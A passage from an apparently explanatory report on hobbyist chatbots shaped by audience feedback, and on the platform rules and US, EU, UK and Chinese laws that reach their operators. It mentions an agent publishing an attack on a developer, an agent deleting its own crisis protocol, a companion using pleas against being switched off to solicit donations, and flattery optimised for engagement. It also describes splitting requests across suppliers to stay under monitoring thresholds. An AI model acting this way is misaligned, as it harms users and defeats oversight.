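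The site's instructions had much clearer effects. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do, they took an average of 88% fewer actions on their first day. After the March checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%, though the records cover only the first few days. But the agents' similar self-descriptions and flattering tone persisted through all six changes to the instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, which suggests these traits came from the underlying models.

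Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In Moltbook's early weeks, the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. An operator who trained a bot on votes from that period would have had almost no record of disapproval.

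## Rules set by model suppliers, platforms and communities

Downvotes did little to restrain the worst accounts on Moltbook. Model suppliers, platforms and communities can stop a hobbyist's bot without going to court, though each sees only part of what the bot does.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | When they are likely to notice a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company renting out the model | Every request the bot sends, including its instructions | Warn the operator, slow the bot down or cut it off | Quickly if software flags a request, otherwise after a complaint or news story |
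| Owner of a downloadable model | The bot's public posts | Object, or withdraw permission to use the model | After the bot becomes known |
| Site hosting the model | The model's page and download count | Restrict or delete the download | After people try the model or complain |
| Network where the bot posts | Posts, replies and likes | Delete posts or suspend the account | After a report or an automated check |
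| Community the bot talks to | What the bot says there | Complain, ignore the bot or remove it | Often within minutes |

Unless the model supplier and the social network compare records, only the bot's operator can connect a change in the bot with the reactions that led to it. The supplier can read the operator's instructions but doesn't usually know how many likes a post gets, and the network has the likes but can't see the instructions.

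### OpenAI and Project December

In 2020, Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, opened Project December, a website where visitors could chat with ready-made characters, such as the warm and curious Samantha, or write their own. The site used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI was then offering to selected testers, and Rohrer had borrowed a tester's login.

Few people noticed the site until July 2021, when the San Francisco Chronicle described how a man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Days after the Chronicle article appeared, the company told him it was worried that people could make racist or overtly sexual bots. To continue, he would have to accept an automated monitoring tool, among other conditions. Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he posted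 that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence". He kept Samantha running for a while on weaker models, then shut it down.

Rohrer argued that adults could decide for themselves whether to talk to an AI, and that nobody should monitor what he called "the most private conversation you can have". The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI and dismissed the project as "snake oil". The privacy argument has some force because a monitoring tool would have examined grieving people's messages, but those messages already went through OpenAI's servers, so they were never private from the company. The consent argument is weaker because someone can agree to chat with a bot without expecting it to encourage self-harm, which was one of OpenAI's concerns.

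OpenAI seems to have acted only when the press and Rohrer himself drew attention to the site, about a year after it opened. It later gave up one way of finding out about such sites sooner, the requirement that developers register their applications. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company replaced registration in November 2022 with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. The early rules were strict about bots in particular. In February 2021 OpenAI made clear that it did not allow tweet generators at all, so a Twitter bot that wrote its posts with GPT-3 could have broken the rules even if its posts were harmless.

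### What OpenAI and Anthropic require now

OpenAI's current policies took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

| Subject | OpenAI's usage policies | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | No specific requirement, but no deceit or impersonation | Required at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface |
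| Companion chatbots | No specific rule | No specific rule, but no erotic chats |
| Training on the model's output | Not for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Not without Anthropic's permission |
| Change through audience feedback | No rule | No rule |

OpenAI used to be stricter about companions and disclosure. Its January 2024 rules required chatbots to disclose that they were AI and banned romantic companions from its store for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users could publish. "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart" appeared there anyway, and The Decoder noted that users took only two days to break the rule. OpenAI looked for violations with automated systems, human reviewers and reports from users. BOOM, an Indian news site, reported that the company was also planning to pay creators according to how much people used their GPTs. In the logs that Moore and colleagues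 studied, conversations tended to last much longer after romantic messages, so the banned bots might have been among the best earners.

OpenAI bars sexual or violent role-play with minors. In March 2026 it also released ready-made teen safety policies that developers can use in their own products, including one on romantic or violent role-play. The company intended these policies as a starting point and not a guarantee of safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

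Anthropic's disclosure rule suits an app better than it suits a bot that replies to strangers on a social network, where the whole conversation may be one post. A note in the bot's profile might count as part of the interface, but many people read a reply without opening the profile.

Both companies prohibit certain uses and results, such as harassment and manipulation. An operator breaks these rules when their bot bullies somebody, even if likes gradually turned a gentle bot into a bully. Anthropic also holds people responsible for what their agents do. Under this policy, an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who says the agent published its attack before they had read it, could not use that as an excuse.

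The rules on training come closest to regulating feedback. OpenAI forbids using its models to write, select or score training material for a model intended as a substitute for its own, including by supplying rankings or rewards. It says such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. A hobbyist who had GPT play a simulated audience, as El and Zou did, could break this rule by training a general assistant on its feedback. A bot that only writes joke headlines is probably not a substitute for ChatGPT, though OpenAI doesn't say exactly what counts as one. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new wording as a clarification of existing restrictions.

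Anthropic's rule is broader because it covers training any AI model on Claude's output. Andy Ayrey trained Truth Terminal on his conversations with Claude, and he would need permission to do that under the current policy.

These rules may affect how hobbyists use feedback. Someone whose bot runs on Claude can't collect its most popular posts and fine-tune another model on them without Anthropic's permission. But the company's policy doesn't stop them from pasting the same posts into the bot's system prompt as examples, or from letting the bot record in its memory what people liked.

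### Twitch suspends Neuro-sama

Vedal relaunched Neuro-sama on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022, with a voice and an animated body. On 28 December a viewer asked what it thought about the Holocaust, and it replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it." In Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023), Vedal blamed Neuro-sama's attempts to respond wittily to chat messages. He said he had already strengthened the filters and was selecting training data by hand, and that a team now moderated the chat and checked everything Neuro-sama said.

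Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks on 11 January 2023. Vedal told fans he was "not sure why something about hateful conduct" and that he would try to appeal, according to a second Kotaku report (2023). Anime News Network (2023) noted that Twitch's rules on hateful conduct prohibit denying the Holocaust. The chatbot's remark about the Holocaust is the most likely reason for the suspension, but Twitch did not confirm it. If it was the reason, the penalty came two weeks after the offence and after Vedal had tried to fix the problem.

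Twitch could suspend Neuro-sama, but any changes to the bot had to come from Vedal. He said the suspension would give him time to make improvements. When the stream returned on 25 January, Neuro-sama was less foul-mouthed but still eccentric. When a filter blocks a remark, Neuro-sama now says "filtered" instead, so viewers know they have missed something. Vedal can switch off any of the filters.

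Neuro-sama's creator got different feedback from his audience than from Twitch. Kotaku suggested that many viewers watched to see Neuro-sama go off script, and predicted that the suspension would make the chatbot more popular. The channel had almost 100,000 followers when Twitch suspended it and nearly 140,000 by 4 February. It had already been growing quickly, so the suspension may not have caused the increase. But the suspension evidently did no lasting damage, because the channel has since become the third most-subscribed in Twitch's history.

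Viewers also gained more direct influence in February 2023, when Vedal began holding streams in which he works on the code and hears their suggestions. Wu and Lingel studied 15 months of Neuro-sama's streams and its fans' Discord server. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*, they think the machine, the developer and the audience together make the character seem authentic. The rule that Twitch applied covered what the character said on air, regardless of whether a viewer's suggestion, the training text or chance had produced the words.

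### Labels on automated accounts

Some platforms label bot accounts. Discord puts a tag beside a bot's name. In 2022 Twitter introduced a label that operators could add to their automated accounts, and the label also showed the account of the person running the bot. GitHub's terms of service have long allowed automated accounts if a person accepts the terms for them and takes responsibility for what they do.

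Requiring a tag lets readers know that they are dealing with software, and requiring a named person gives them somebody to complain to. An operator known only to the network can still remain anonymous to everyone else, as MJ Rathbun's did.

A label doesn't show how the bot has changed or why. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison complained about bots on X that post bland replies, often ending with a question to "drive engagement" (Willison, 2026). Labelling all these bots would help people ignore them. But if enough people still answered the questions, an operator who counted replies would have a reason to make the bots ask more.

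### Bots that no supplier can switch off

OpenAI had power over Rohrer because he had no equally good replacement for GPT-3. By July 2025, Willison (2025) had run downloadable models with 30 billion and 106 billion weights on his own laptop. An operator who runs a model locally sends no requests to a supplier, so no supplier can read the bot's instructions or cut it off.

A company that releases a model's weights may forbid certain uses in its licence. It can tell an operator to stop, but an operator who ignores it can keep running the model unless a court steps in. Frank, GPT-4chan and Truth Terminal all used downloadable models, and there is no sign that the models' owners tried to stop the bots. A hosting site can prevent new downloads, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, but it can't recall copies people already have.

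Operators can also hide a bot's behaviour by dividing its work among several suppliers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. If each supplier investigates an account after five suspicious requests, an agent that spreads 12 such requests evenly across four suppliers sends only three to each and triggers no investigation.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need approval. The rule may help OpenAI find out who is reselling access, but it doesn't let OpenAI see how the same bot uses a rival's model.

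The network remains a useful check on a public bot because it can remove the bot's account no matter which model generated the posts. A companion that runs at home and talks to one person has no such check, so its operator may be the only person able to notice trouble and act on it.

Luke Whiting and a friend built a chatbot to entertain people, and it received thousands of messages. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* recounts that many of the users turned out to be suffering. Some were close to losing their homes, others expressed thoughts of self-harm, and a few chatted with the bot incessantly. The founders closed the bot after reading what people were writing. If they had looked only at the number of messages, the people who chatted incessantly would have seemed like their most satisfied users.

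### Botender

A Discord server's administrators decide which bots to install, but they often have to choose from bots that outsiders made. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets a server's members write and change a shared bot together.

The bot's behaviour is divided into tasks, each with a trigger and an action written in ordinary English. In one group's task, the trigger was angry or aggressive language, and the action was to act like an old-fashioned cowboy calming his horse. Anyone with permission can propose a new task or edit an existing one.

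Before a change goes live, the system shows community members how the altered bot would reply. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks the instructions for vague phrases, overly narrow wording and possible side effects on the community. It writes messages that might expose these problems, gets the bot's actual replies and discards the examples that don't show the problem. Members see five of the remaining examples, vote on whether each reply is good or bad, discuss disagreements on Discord and revise the instructions. After every edit, the system reruns the saved examples so members can see whether fixing one reply has made another worse. By default, three people must vote for a change before anyone can deploy it.

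Kuo and colleagues first checked whether these awkward examples were more useful than ordinary ones. They recruited 90 people with experience of online communities and gave each person the instructions for one of nine bots, with five examples of each kind. Most people thought the Botender set revealed more problems. Botender's examples also scored modestly higher when rated individually, averaging 4.1 against 3.5 for revealing ways to improve the bot and 3.9 against 3.2 for being likely to divide opinion.

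The researchers then tested the whole system for five days with 31 people on six Discord servers. The communities included a group of five friends, the fans of an indie band and a student organisation with 429 members. Participants made 137 proposals and deployed 69 tasks. They edited proposals in response to a specific example 59% of the time and a more general issue 37% of the time. They gave an average of 6.10 out of 7 when asked whether the bot reflected their community's needs and culture, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using the system.

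The amount of activity is less impressive than it looks because participants received $100 each and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, for a required total of 155 contributions over the five days. Each group also had to deploy at least three tasks. The trial therefore doesn't show whether people would do this work unpaid, or still be doing it after six months. Participants also rated a bot they had just made themselves, and no comparison group designed one without the examples.

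The participants' comments are better evidence that seeing a bot's sample replies can change a decision. Members of one group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after its samples dismissed people's feelings. In another group, some people were uneasy about a task that mentioned religion, but the samples reassured them and they agreed to deploy it.

The bot didn't learn from participants' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes the way Chai's reward models learned from users, though some participants expected it to. Somebody had to rewrite the instructions, and other people had to approve the new version. Kuo and colleagues suggest that later systems could use the votes to propose edits, but they want people to decide whether to accept them. This is slower than automatic training, but the community can see what changed and reverse it.

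The version they tested answered one message at a time and had no memory, so the test examples couldn't show whether a bot becomes more flattering over a long conversation or has rewritten its own personality file. An operator could adapt the method by running the same saved examples every week with the bot's current memory loaded. Changes in the replies would be a warning even if nobody had edited the instructions.

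### Can an audience restrain its own bot?

When a community controls a bot in this way, the same people influence the bot and set its limits. If members enjoy cruel jokes, they can vote for more of them. Kazemi stopped his bot Two Headlines from making a joke that some of its fans especially liked. If those fans had voted on it, they might well have kept it.

A small minority of members may be enough to change a bot's design. The six servers had 594 members in total, and about 5% of them took part in the trial. On the largest server, three votes were 0.7% of the membership. By default, only administrators can see the channel where people discuss the bot's design. Administrators can let others in, and a community can raise the number of votes it requires. Otherwise, a few of the administrator's friends may decide for the whole community.

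Control of a bot can also return to one person. One participant with administrative rights on a server thought they should be able to remove a task without other people's votes, and was the only one of the 31 participants who did not want to keep using Botender. Kuo and colleagues point out that setting the threshold to one vote and letting only one administrator make edits would satisfy such a person. This would restore the usual arrangement of a single operator, but with better testing.

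Voting on examples should restrain a bot better than counting likes. The Laser Syriacum's tally could not record that people disliked its astrology pictures, whereas Botender collects bad marks as well as good ones. People also see the bot's replies and vote before a change goes live. And the Jet Set Radio fans who redirected the Laser Syriacum were mostly temporary visitors, while the members of a server have to keep sharing it with the bot they approve.

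The method is therefore most promising against changes that the members don't want. It offers little protection to people outside the group. Scott Shambaugh had no vote on MJ Rathbun's instructions, and if every member of a server had found the attack on him funny, they could have approved it unanimously. He would still have had to ask GitHub or a model supplier to intervene, and to rely on them to notice his complaint.

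## Laws on chatbots and whether they reach a lone operator

Shambaugh could also have sued for defamation, which applies to individuals as well as companies, but he would first have had to find out who ran MJ Rathbun. The new chatbot laws would mostly not have helped him, because they protect people who talk to a bot, and he was only someone it wrote about.

Several American statutes cover any person who makes a companion chatbot available, with no exception for small or unpaid bots. They can therefore apply to hobbyists, although the best-known lawsuits over chatbots concern companies.

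### Which bots the American states cover

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Hawaii's took effect when the governor signed it on 14 July 2026 (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*). Five more take effect in January 2027 and the other four in July 2027.

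*Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) sorts the twelve laws by how they describe a chatbot. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska describe it most broadly. The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, for example, covers publicly accessible AI with "the primary purpose of simulating human conversation and interaction". A bot can fit this description without being a companion or remembering its users.

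California, Connecticut and Washington go by what a bot can do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot gives human-like replies, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) leaves out the words about social needs, so its definition is wider. (Lawyers differ about Connecticut, which Tobey and colleagues group with Iowa.)

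Laws in Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island cover only bots designed to simulate a lasting relationship. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, such a bot remembers earlier conversations to personalise new ones, asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) and Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) contain nearly the same test. A bot that never brings up feelings unprompted may fall outside all five laws.

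A bot could come to meet one of these definitions even if its operator never meant to build a companion. Suppose an operator chooses drafts by whether people keep replying, and questions about feelings get the most replies. The bot might start asking them regularly. In New York, the operator could argue that nobody designed the bot to do this, though a prosecutor would point out that the operator designed the selection process. The argument would not help in Washington, where the bot's abilities are enough to meet the definition.

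### Who counts as an operator

| State | Words that define an operator | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| California | "a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user" | Injured users |
| New York | "any person, partnership, association, firm, or business entity" that provides an AI companion | The state |
| Hawaii | "a person who develops and makes available an AI companion to the public" | The state |
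| Washington | Anyone who "makes available or controls access to an AI companion chatbot" | The state and injured users |
| Oregon | "a person that controls or makes" a companion or its platform available | Injured users |
| Iowa | A person who "develops and makes a conversational AI service available to the public" | The state |

None of these definitions sets a minimum number of users or a minimum income, and none excludes free bots. New York's law defines "person" as "any natural person". Several of the laws apply to bots available to users in the state, wherever the operator lives. Somebody in New Zealand could therefore break Washington's law, although Washington would find it hard to collect a penalty.

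California's definition refers to a companion chatbot platform instead of a chatbot. The statute defines this platform, almost circularly, as "a platform that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots", so a hobbyist whose bot replies to people on a social network could claim that the network is the platform. If a court agreed, the network might become the operator of every companion bot on it.

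Most of the exemptions depend on what a bot is for. The usual ones cover customer service, internal business tools, voice-controlled speakers and video-game characters that can discuss only the game. Tobey and colleagues note that Hawaii's law has no exemption for business bots or other narrow functions. Iowa's exemption for bots designed to give output on "a narrow and discrete topic" is probably the most useful to hobbyists. A bot that answers only questions about moss should qualify, at least until its followers get it to discuss other subjects. Iowa also exempts a chatbot that is a minor feature of another program. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) points out that Georgia has no such exemption.

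These laws mostly don't cover people who build companions only for themselves. Hawaii's and Iowa's laws cover only chatbots available to the public, while New York's and Washington's exclude the operator from the definition of a user. But in Washington, a single friend who borrows the companion could count as a user.

The company that supplied the model often has legal protection that the hobbyist lacks. Eichen and Leong list five states, including Hawaii and Iowa, that protect a model's developer when somebody else uses the model to build an unlawful chatbot. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a free model and puts it online therefore can't expect the company that released it to share a penalty.

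### What the operator has to do

All twelve laws require operators to tell people they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Disclosure takes little effort, and in California, Hawaii, Oregon and Iowa the general duty to disclose applies only if a reasonable person might mistake the bot for a human. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) is stricter. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues.

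Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop a bot from claiming to be human, which could be awkward for role-play. An operator whose character is a nineteenth-century sailor has to keep the sailor from saying he is human when a user sincerely asks.

The crisis protocol takes more work. The New York Legislature's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect messages expressing suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and Eichen and Leong think wording like this rules out simple keyword filters. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the bot treats someone who keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. Few hobbyists could meet Oregon's standard without help, although they could add a crisis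 number to a bot in five minutes.

In California, an operator must keep a bot away from users unless there is a protocol. If the protocol is a paragraph in SOUL.md, an agent that edits its own files could delete it while tidying, and the operator may then be breaking the law without having changed anything. The protocol is safer in separate software that checks each message and that the agent can't alter.

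Further duties apply when a user is under 18, but states differ on what the operator must know. California requires actual knowledge, while Oregon's duties apply if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. If a bot has recorded in its memory that a user is in ninth grade, a court could reasonably find that its operator had reason to believe the user was a minor, even if they never opened the file. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) goes further and requires operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, which would be hard for someone whose bot talks to pseudonymous users on somebody else's network.

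### Limits on maximising engagement

Most state limits on engagement are part of the duties owed to minors. Iowa prohibits giving a minor points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but few hobbyist bots give out points. Oregon's broader rule also covers "affirmations" meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the bot.

Washington's list is the most relevant to a bot that has learned from its audience. It includes excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", mimicking romance, and messages that make someone feel guilty for leaving. Training on conversation length could produce any of these. A court could look at the effect of the praise even if nobody designed it, because the general rule that introduces the list refers to techniques that "cause" the bot to prolong an emotional relationship. The rule applies only if the operator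 knows that the user is a minor or the bot is directed to minors.

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits 12 categories of unsafe feature for minors, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law firm Fox Rothschild says these include features that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the bot's safety guardrails, which comes close to regulating feedback. Meta's model for predicting hearts tended to give proper refusals low scores, so an operator who used such a model to choose drafts for teenagers might be offering a prohibited feature.

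While the bill awaited Hochul's signature, Eichen and Leong wrote that its list also included flattery, sycophancy and recalling personal details from earlier sessions. They read the bill as applying to any generative chatbot that converses with people, which would make it much broader than New York's first law.

Adults get far less protection than minors from a bot that has learned to keep people talking. California, Washington, Oregon, Iowa and Hawaii don't prohibit an operator from rewarding a bot for flattering adults, as long as the bot meets the other requirements.

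The maximum penalties can be very large for an individual. Colorado's is $5,000 for each unlawful output, so 200 unlawful replies could cost $1 million. Georgia's is $10,000 for each knowing violation, counted separately for every affected user on every day. An operator who knowingly broke a rule for 30 days, affecting 40 users each day, could in theory owe $12 million. Iowa, Idaho and Nebraska cap the total for one operator at $500,000. A court is unlikely to impose anything near these sums on a hobbyist for an honest mistake, but the hobbyist has to decide whether to publish the bot before knowing what a court would do.

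### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce" by "persons, partnerships, or corporations". A free bot may still fall within commerce if it advertises something or collects data for a business. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a joke bot with no income and no connection to any business.

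Federal law on children's online privacy has a clearer scope, covering only services "operated for commercial purposes". The FTC has so far concentrated on big companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement.

Hawaii and Washington declare that a breach of their chatbot laws is an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce, which makes it harder for an operator to escape those laws by arguing that the bot earns nothing. But a user who sues under Washington's consumer law must show injury to "business or property", and a free bot may hurt someone badly without costing them any money.

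### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system and release it under their own name, and deployers, who use one. A person using AI in "a personal non-professional activity" does not count as a deployer. The definition of a provider has no such exception and applies "whether for payment or free of charge".

An unpaid operator can argue that they are not a provider. To be one, they must place the system on the market or put it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and the European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as generally non-commercial. But putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and that definition does not mention commercial activity.

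Someone who fine-tunes a model and runs it as a public bot under their own name is therefore probably a provider, even if they charge nothing. The case for calling someone a provider is weaker if they upload the model's weights once, as a hobby, and never run a bot.

Publishing a chatbot under an open-source licence makes little difference to a hobbyist's duties. The Act exempts open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from its prohibitions or its transparency duties, and transparency is the main duty of an ordinary chatbot's provider. Fine-tuning a model does not normally make a hobbyist responsible for the underlying model too. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that this happens only when fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

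Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text in a way software can detect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. It left the duty to inform people in place, and its longer delays apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, which have little to do with hobbyist bots. A hobbyist can inform people with a sentence in the bot's profile, but marking a 300-character post is much harder, and most will depend on the model's supplier to do it.

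The Act also prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. If ratings had taught a bot to talk vulnerable people into taking drugs, its operator could not rely solely on the defence that they meant no harm. A regulator would still have to show that the bot's techniques were manipulative in the Act's sense, and ordinary flattery would probably not qualify.

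### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users can come across what other users have posted. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that this includes sites where people make chatbots available to other users, and that it treats what those bots write as user-generated content. The company running the site is therefore responsible for complying with the Act, and the person who made the chatbot counts as a user.

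A hobbyist who runs a site where visitors can publish characters for one another could be the regulated provider if the site has sufficient links to Britain, however small it is. But a site with a single bot that talks to each visitor privately may fall outside these rules, because no user sees what another has posted. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, which would cover the single-bot site too.

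China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 defined providers as organisations or individuals, so it did not exempt a lone operator serving the public. However, it required a burdensome security assessment mainly for services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. This rule covered adults as well as children, unlike the American limits on engagement.

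### Character.AI and its authors

Regulators have mostly pursued platforms rather than the people who write the characters, and Character.AI is the clearest example. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a notice that a large group of state attorneys general filed in court in October. According to the attorneys general, only Kentucky's had sued the company by then. That suit, filed in January 2026, also named the company's founders. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor.

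Anybody can write a character on the platform, so an amateur may well have given that one its profession. According to the notice, neither action was against an author. The company was a more practical target because it had the records, the money and the ability to remove every similar character at once, whereas an author might be a pseudonymous teenager who had left the site long ago.

The company also faced private lawsuits over the deaths and self-harm of young users. It settled several of them earlier in the year, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and began trying to sell its business, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

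Two days after the filing, the attorneys general listed conditions they would want a buyer to meet. These included age checks that did not rely only on the user's word, limits on minors' open-ended chats, safeguards for people in crisis and the removal of characters that claimed to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted to stop the buyer from training models on chats "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented". Such a condition would limit how the audience could change the shared model.

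The states had good reason to press for binding terms. Character.AI had voluntarily barred under-18s from open-ended chat, and the states warned that a buyer could reverse this at any time. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page form of contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set.

On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that 42 attorneys general objected, mainly to the sale of private chats. They also told the court that the platform could not be sold "without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require". The judge made Character.AI identify the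 bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. An affiliate of Disney is to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

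Adult authors should keep their accounts and characters if the sale goes through. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of under-18s or the associated data. This protects children's privacy, but it could also remove characters that children wrote and other people still talk to. The announcement does not cover what will happen to those characters. It also gives authors no say in the model, filters or rankings that the new owner will use, so a character may behave quite differently after the bankruptcy even if its description is unchanged.

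### A free bot on Bluesky

A bot like Void might answer anyone on Bluesky, keep notes about them and earn nothing. New York's first law and Hawaii's law probably don't cover such a bot if it explains things and never starts a conversation about feelings. California's law might, because the bot has a human-like manner and can remember people, although its operator could argue that Bluesky is the platform. To be safe, an operator could put an AI notice in the bot's profile and publish a crisis protocol on a web page.

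From January 2027 Washington's law will fit the bot better. The operator will have to give notice at the start of each interaction, which on Bluesky probably means in the first reply to each person. They will also have to publish how many crisis referrals the bot made in the previous year. From July, Iowa's law may apply too if the bot's main purpose is conversation.

In the EU, the operator is probably a provider and must make sure people know they are talking to software. In Britain, the duties fall on Bluesky, not the operator. In the US, the FTC would struggle to connect the bot with commerce.

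Almost none of this should apply to a bot that only posts, such as @everyword, because it does not hold conversations. Switching off replies is the simplest legal precaution for a hobbyist who wants to avoid paperwork.

### A character on a company's platform

If someone creates a flirtatious vampire character on a company's site and a million strangers talk to it, the company is plainly the operator under California's law, because it makes the platform available. The company also develops and provides the underlying service, so it fits the definitions in Iowa and Hawaii better than the person who wrote the character's description does.

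It is less certain whether the laws in Oregon and Washington cover the author. Oregon's definition covers a person who "controls" a companion, and an author can rewrite or delete the vampire. Washington's covers anyone who makes a companion available, which the author did by publishing it. A court could read either law as covering the author as well as the site. But an author can't install a crisis detector, check ages or display a notice every three hours on someone else's site. Requiring an author to do so would make little sense, which is a good reason for a court to read the laws as covering only the site.

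The author can still break other laws. Someone who wrote a character to impersonate and defame a neighbour would not be protected just because a company supplied the model. The difficult cases are between these extremes, such as an author who reads that teenagers love the vampire and rewrites it to beg them not to leave. A regulator would most obviously target the company, but the company could truthfully say that the author chose the words.

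### A self-hosted companion with donations

An operator faces the most legal risk when they run a companion on their own computer, let the public talk to it through their own website and ask for donations. They control the bot, the site and the model, so they can't argue that a platform is responsible instead. If the companion remembers people and asks about their feelings, it meets even New York's narrow test. The operator must already provide notices and have a crisis protocol there, and will have similar duties in the states whose laws take effect in 2027.

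Donations don't affect whether someone is an operator under the American definitions, but they give the FTC a better argument that the bot affects commerce, and they weaken a claim in Europe that the operator is only a hobbyist who occasionally supplies software. They would matter most if the bot itself asked for the money. Washington prohibits seeking gifts or payments from minors "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A companion bot that has learned that "I don't want to be switched off" brings in donations could easily break this rule, particularly if the operator has never checked which messages come before a payment.

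In Britain, the companion may fall outside the current rules on user-to-user services because each visitor talks to it in private. The laws place the heaviest burden on operators of this kind of bot, but regulators are least likely to notice these operators before someone complains, because no model supplier or social network can see the bot.

### Should hobbyists be exempt?

A general exemption would prevent some injustice. A company can hire a lawyer to work out whether its bot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", but a student with a free bot has to guess, and a wrong guess could cost more than they own. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), written while the bill was before the legislature, objected that vague definitions would make compliance "a guessing game". Reason was writing about platforms generally, but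 the objection is stronger for people without lawyers.

Some safeguards could also make a small bot more dangerous. To check ages properly, a hobbyist might have to handle identity documents, and a leaked passport is worse than many things a chatbot could say. Detecting suicidal messages means analysing private conversations. If a bot has ten users who all know one another and its operator has to publish that it made one crisis referral last year, they may be able to guess whom it concerned. (California and Oregon forbid personal information in their reports, but leaving out the name is little protection in a group that small.)

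The argument against an exemption is that someone who tells a bot they want to die needs the same response whether a company or a student runs it. Luke Whiting and his friend closed their bot after reading messages like that, but another operator might never have read them. A hobbyist is also less likely than someone at a company to have a colleague who would object.

An exemption for free bots would be easy to abuse too. A company could give a companion bot away, collect the conversations and sell something else. If the law exempted anyone without a company, it wouldn't apply to someone who runs a donation-funded companion with thousands of users, but it would apply to two friends who had registered a business for a bot that almost nobody used.

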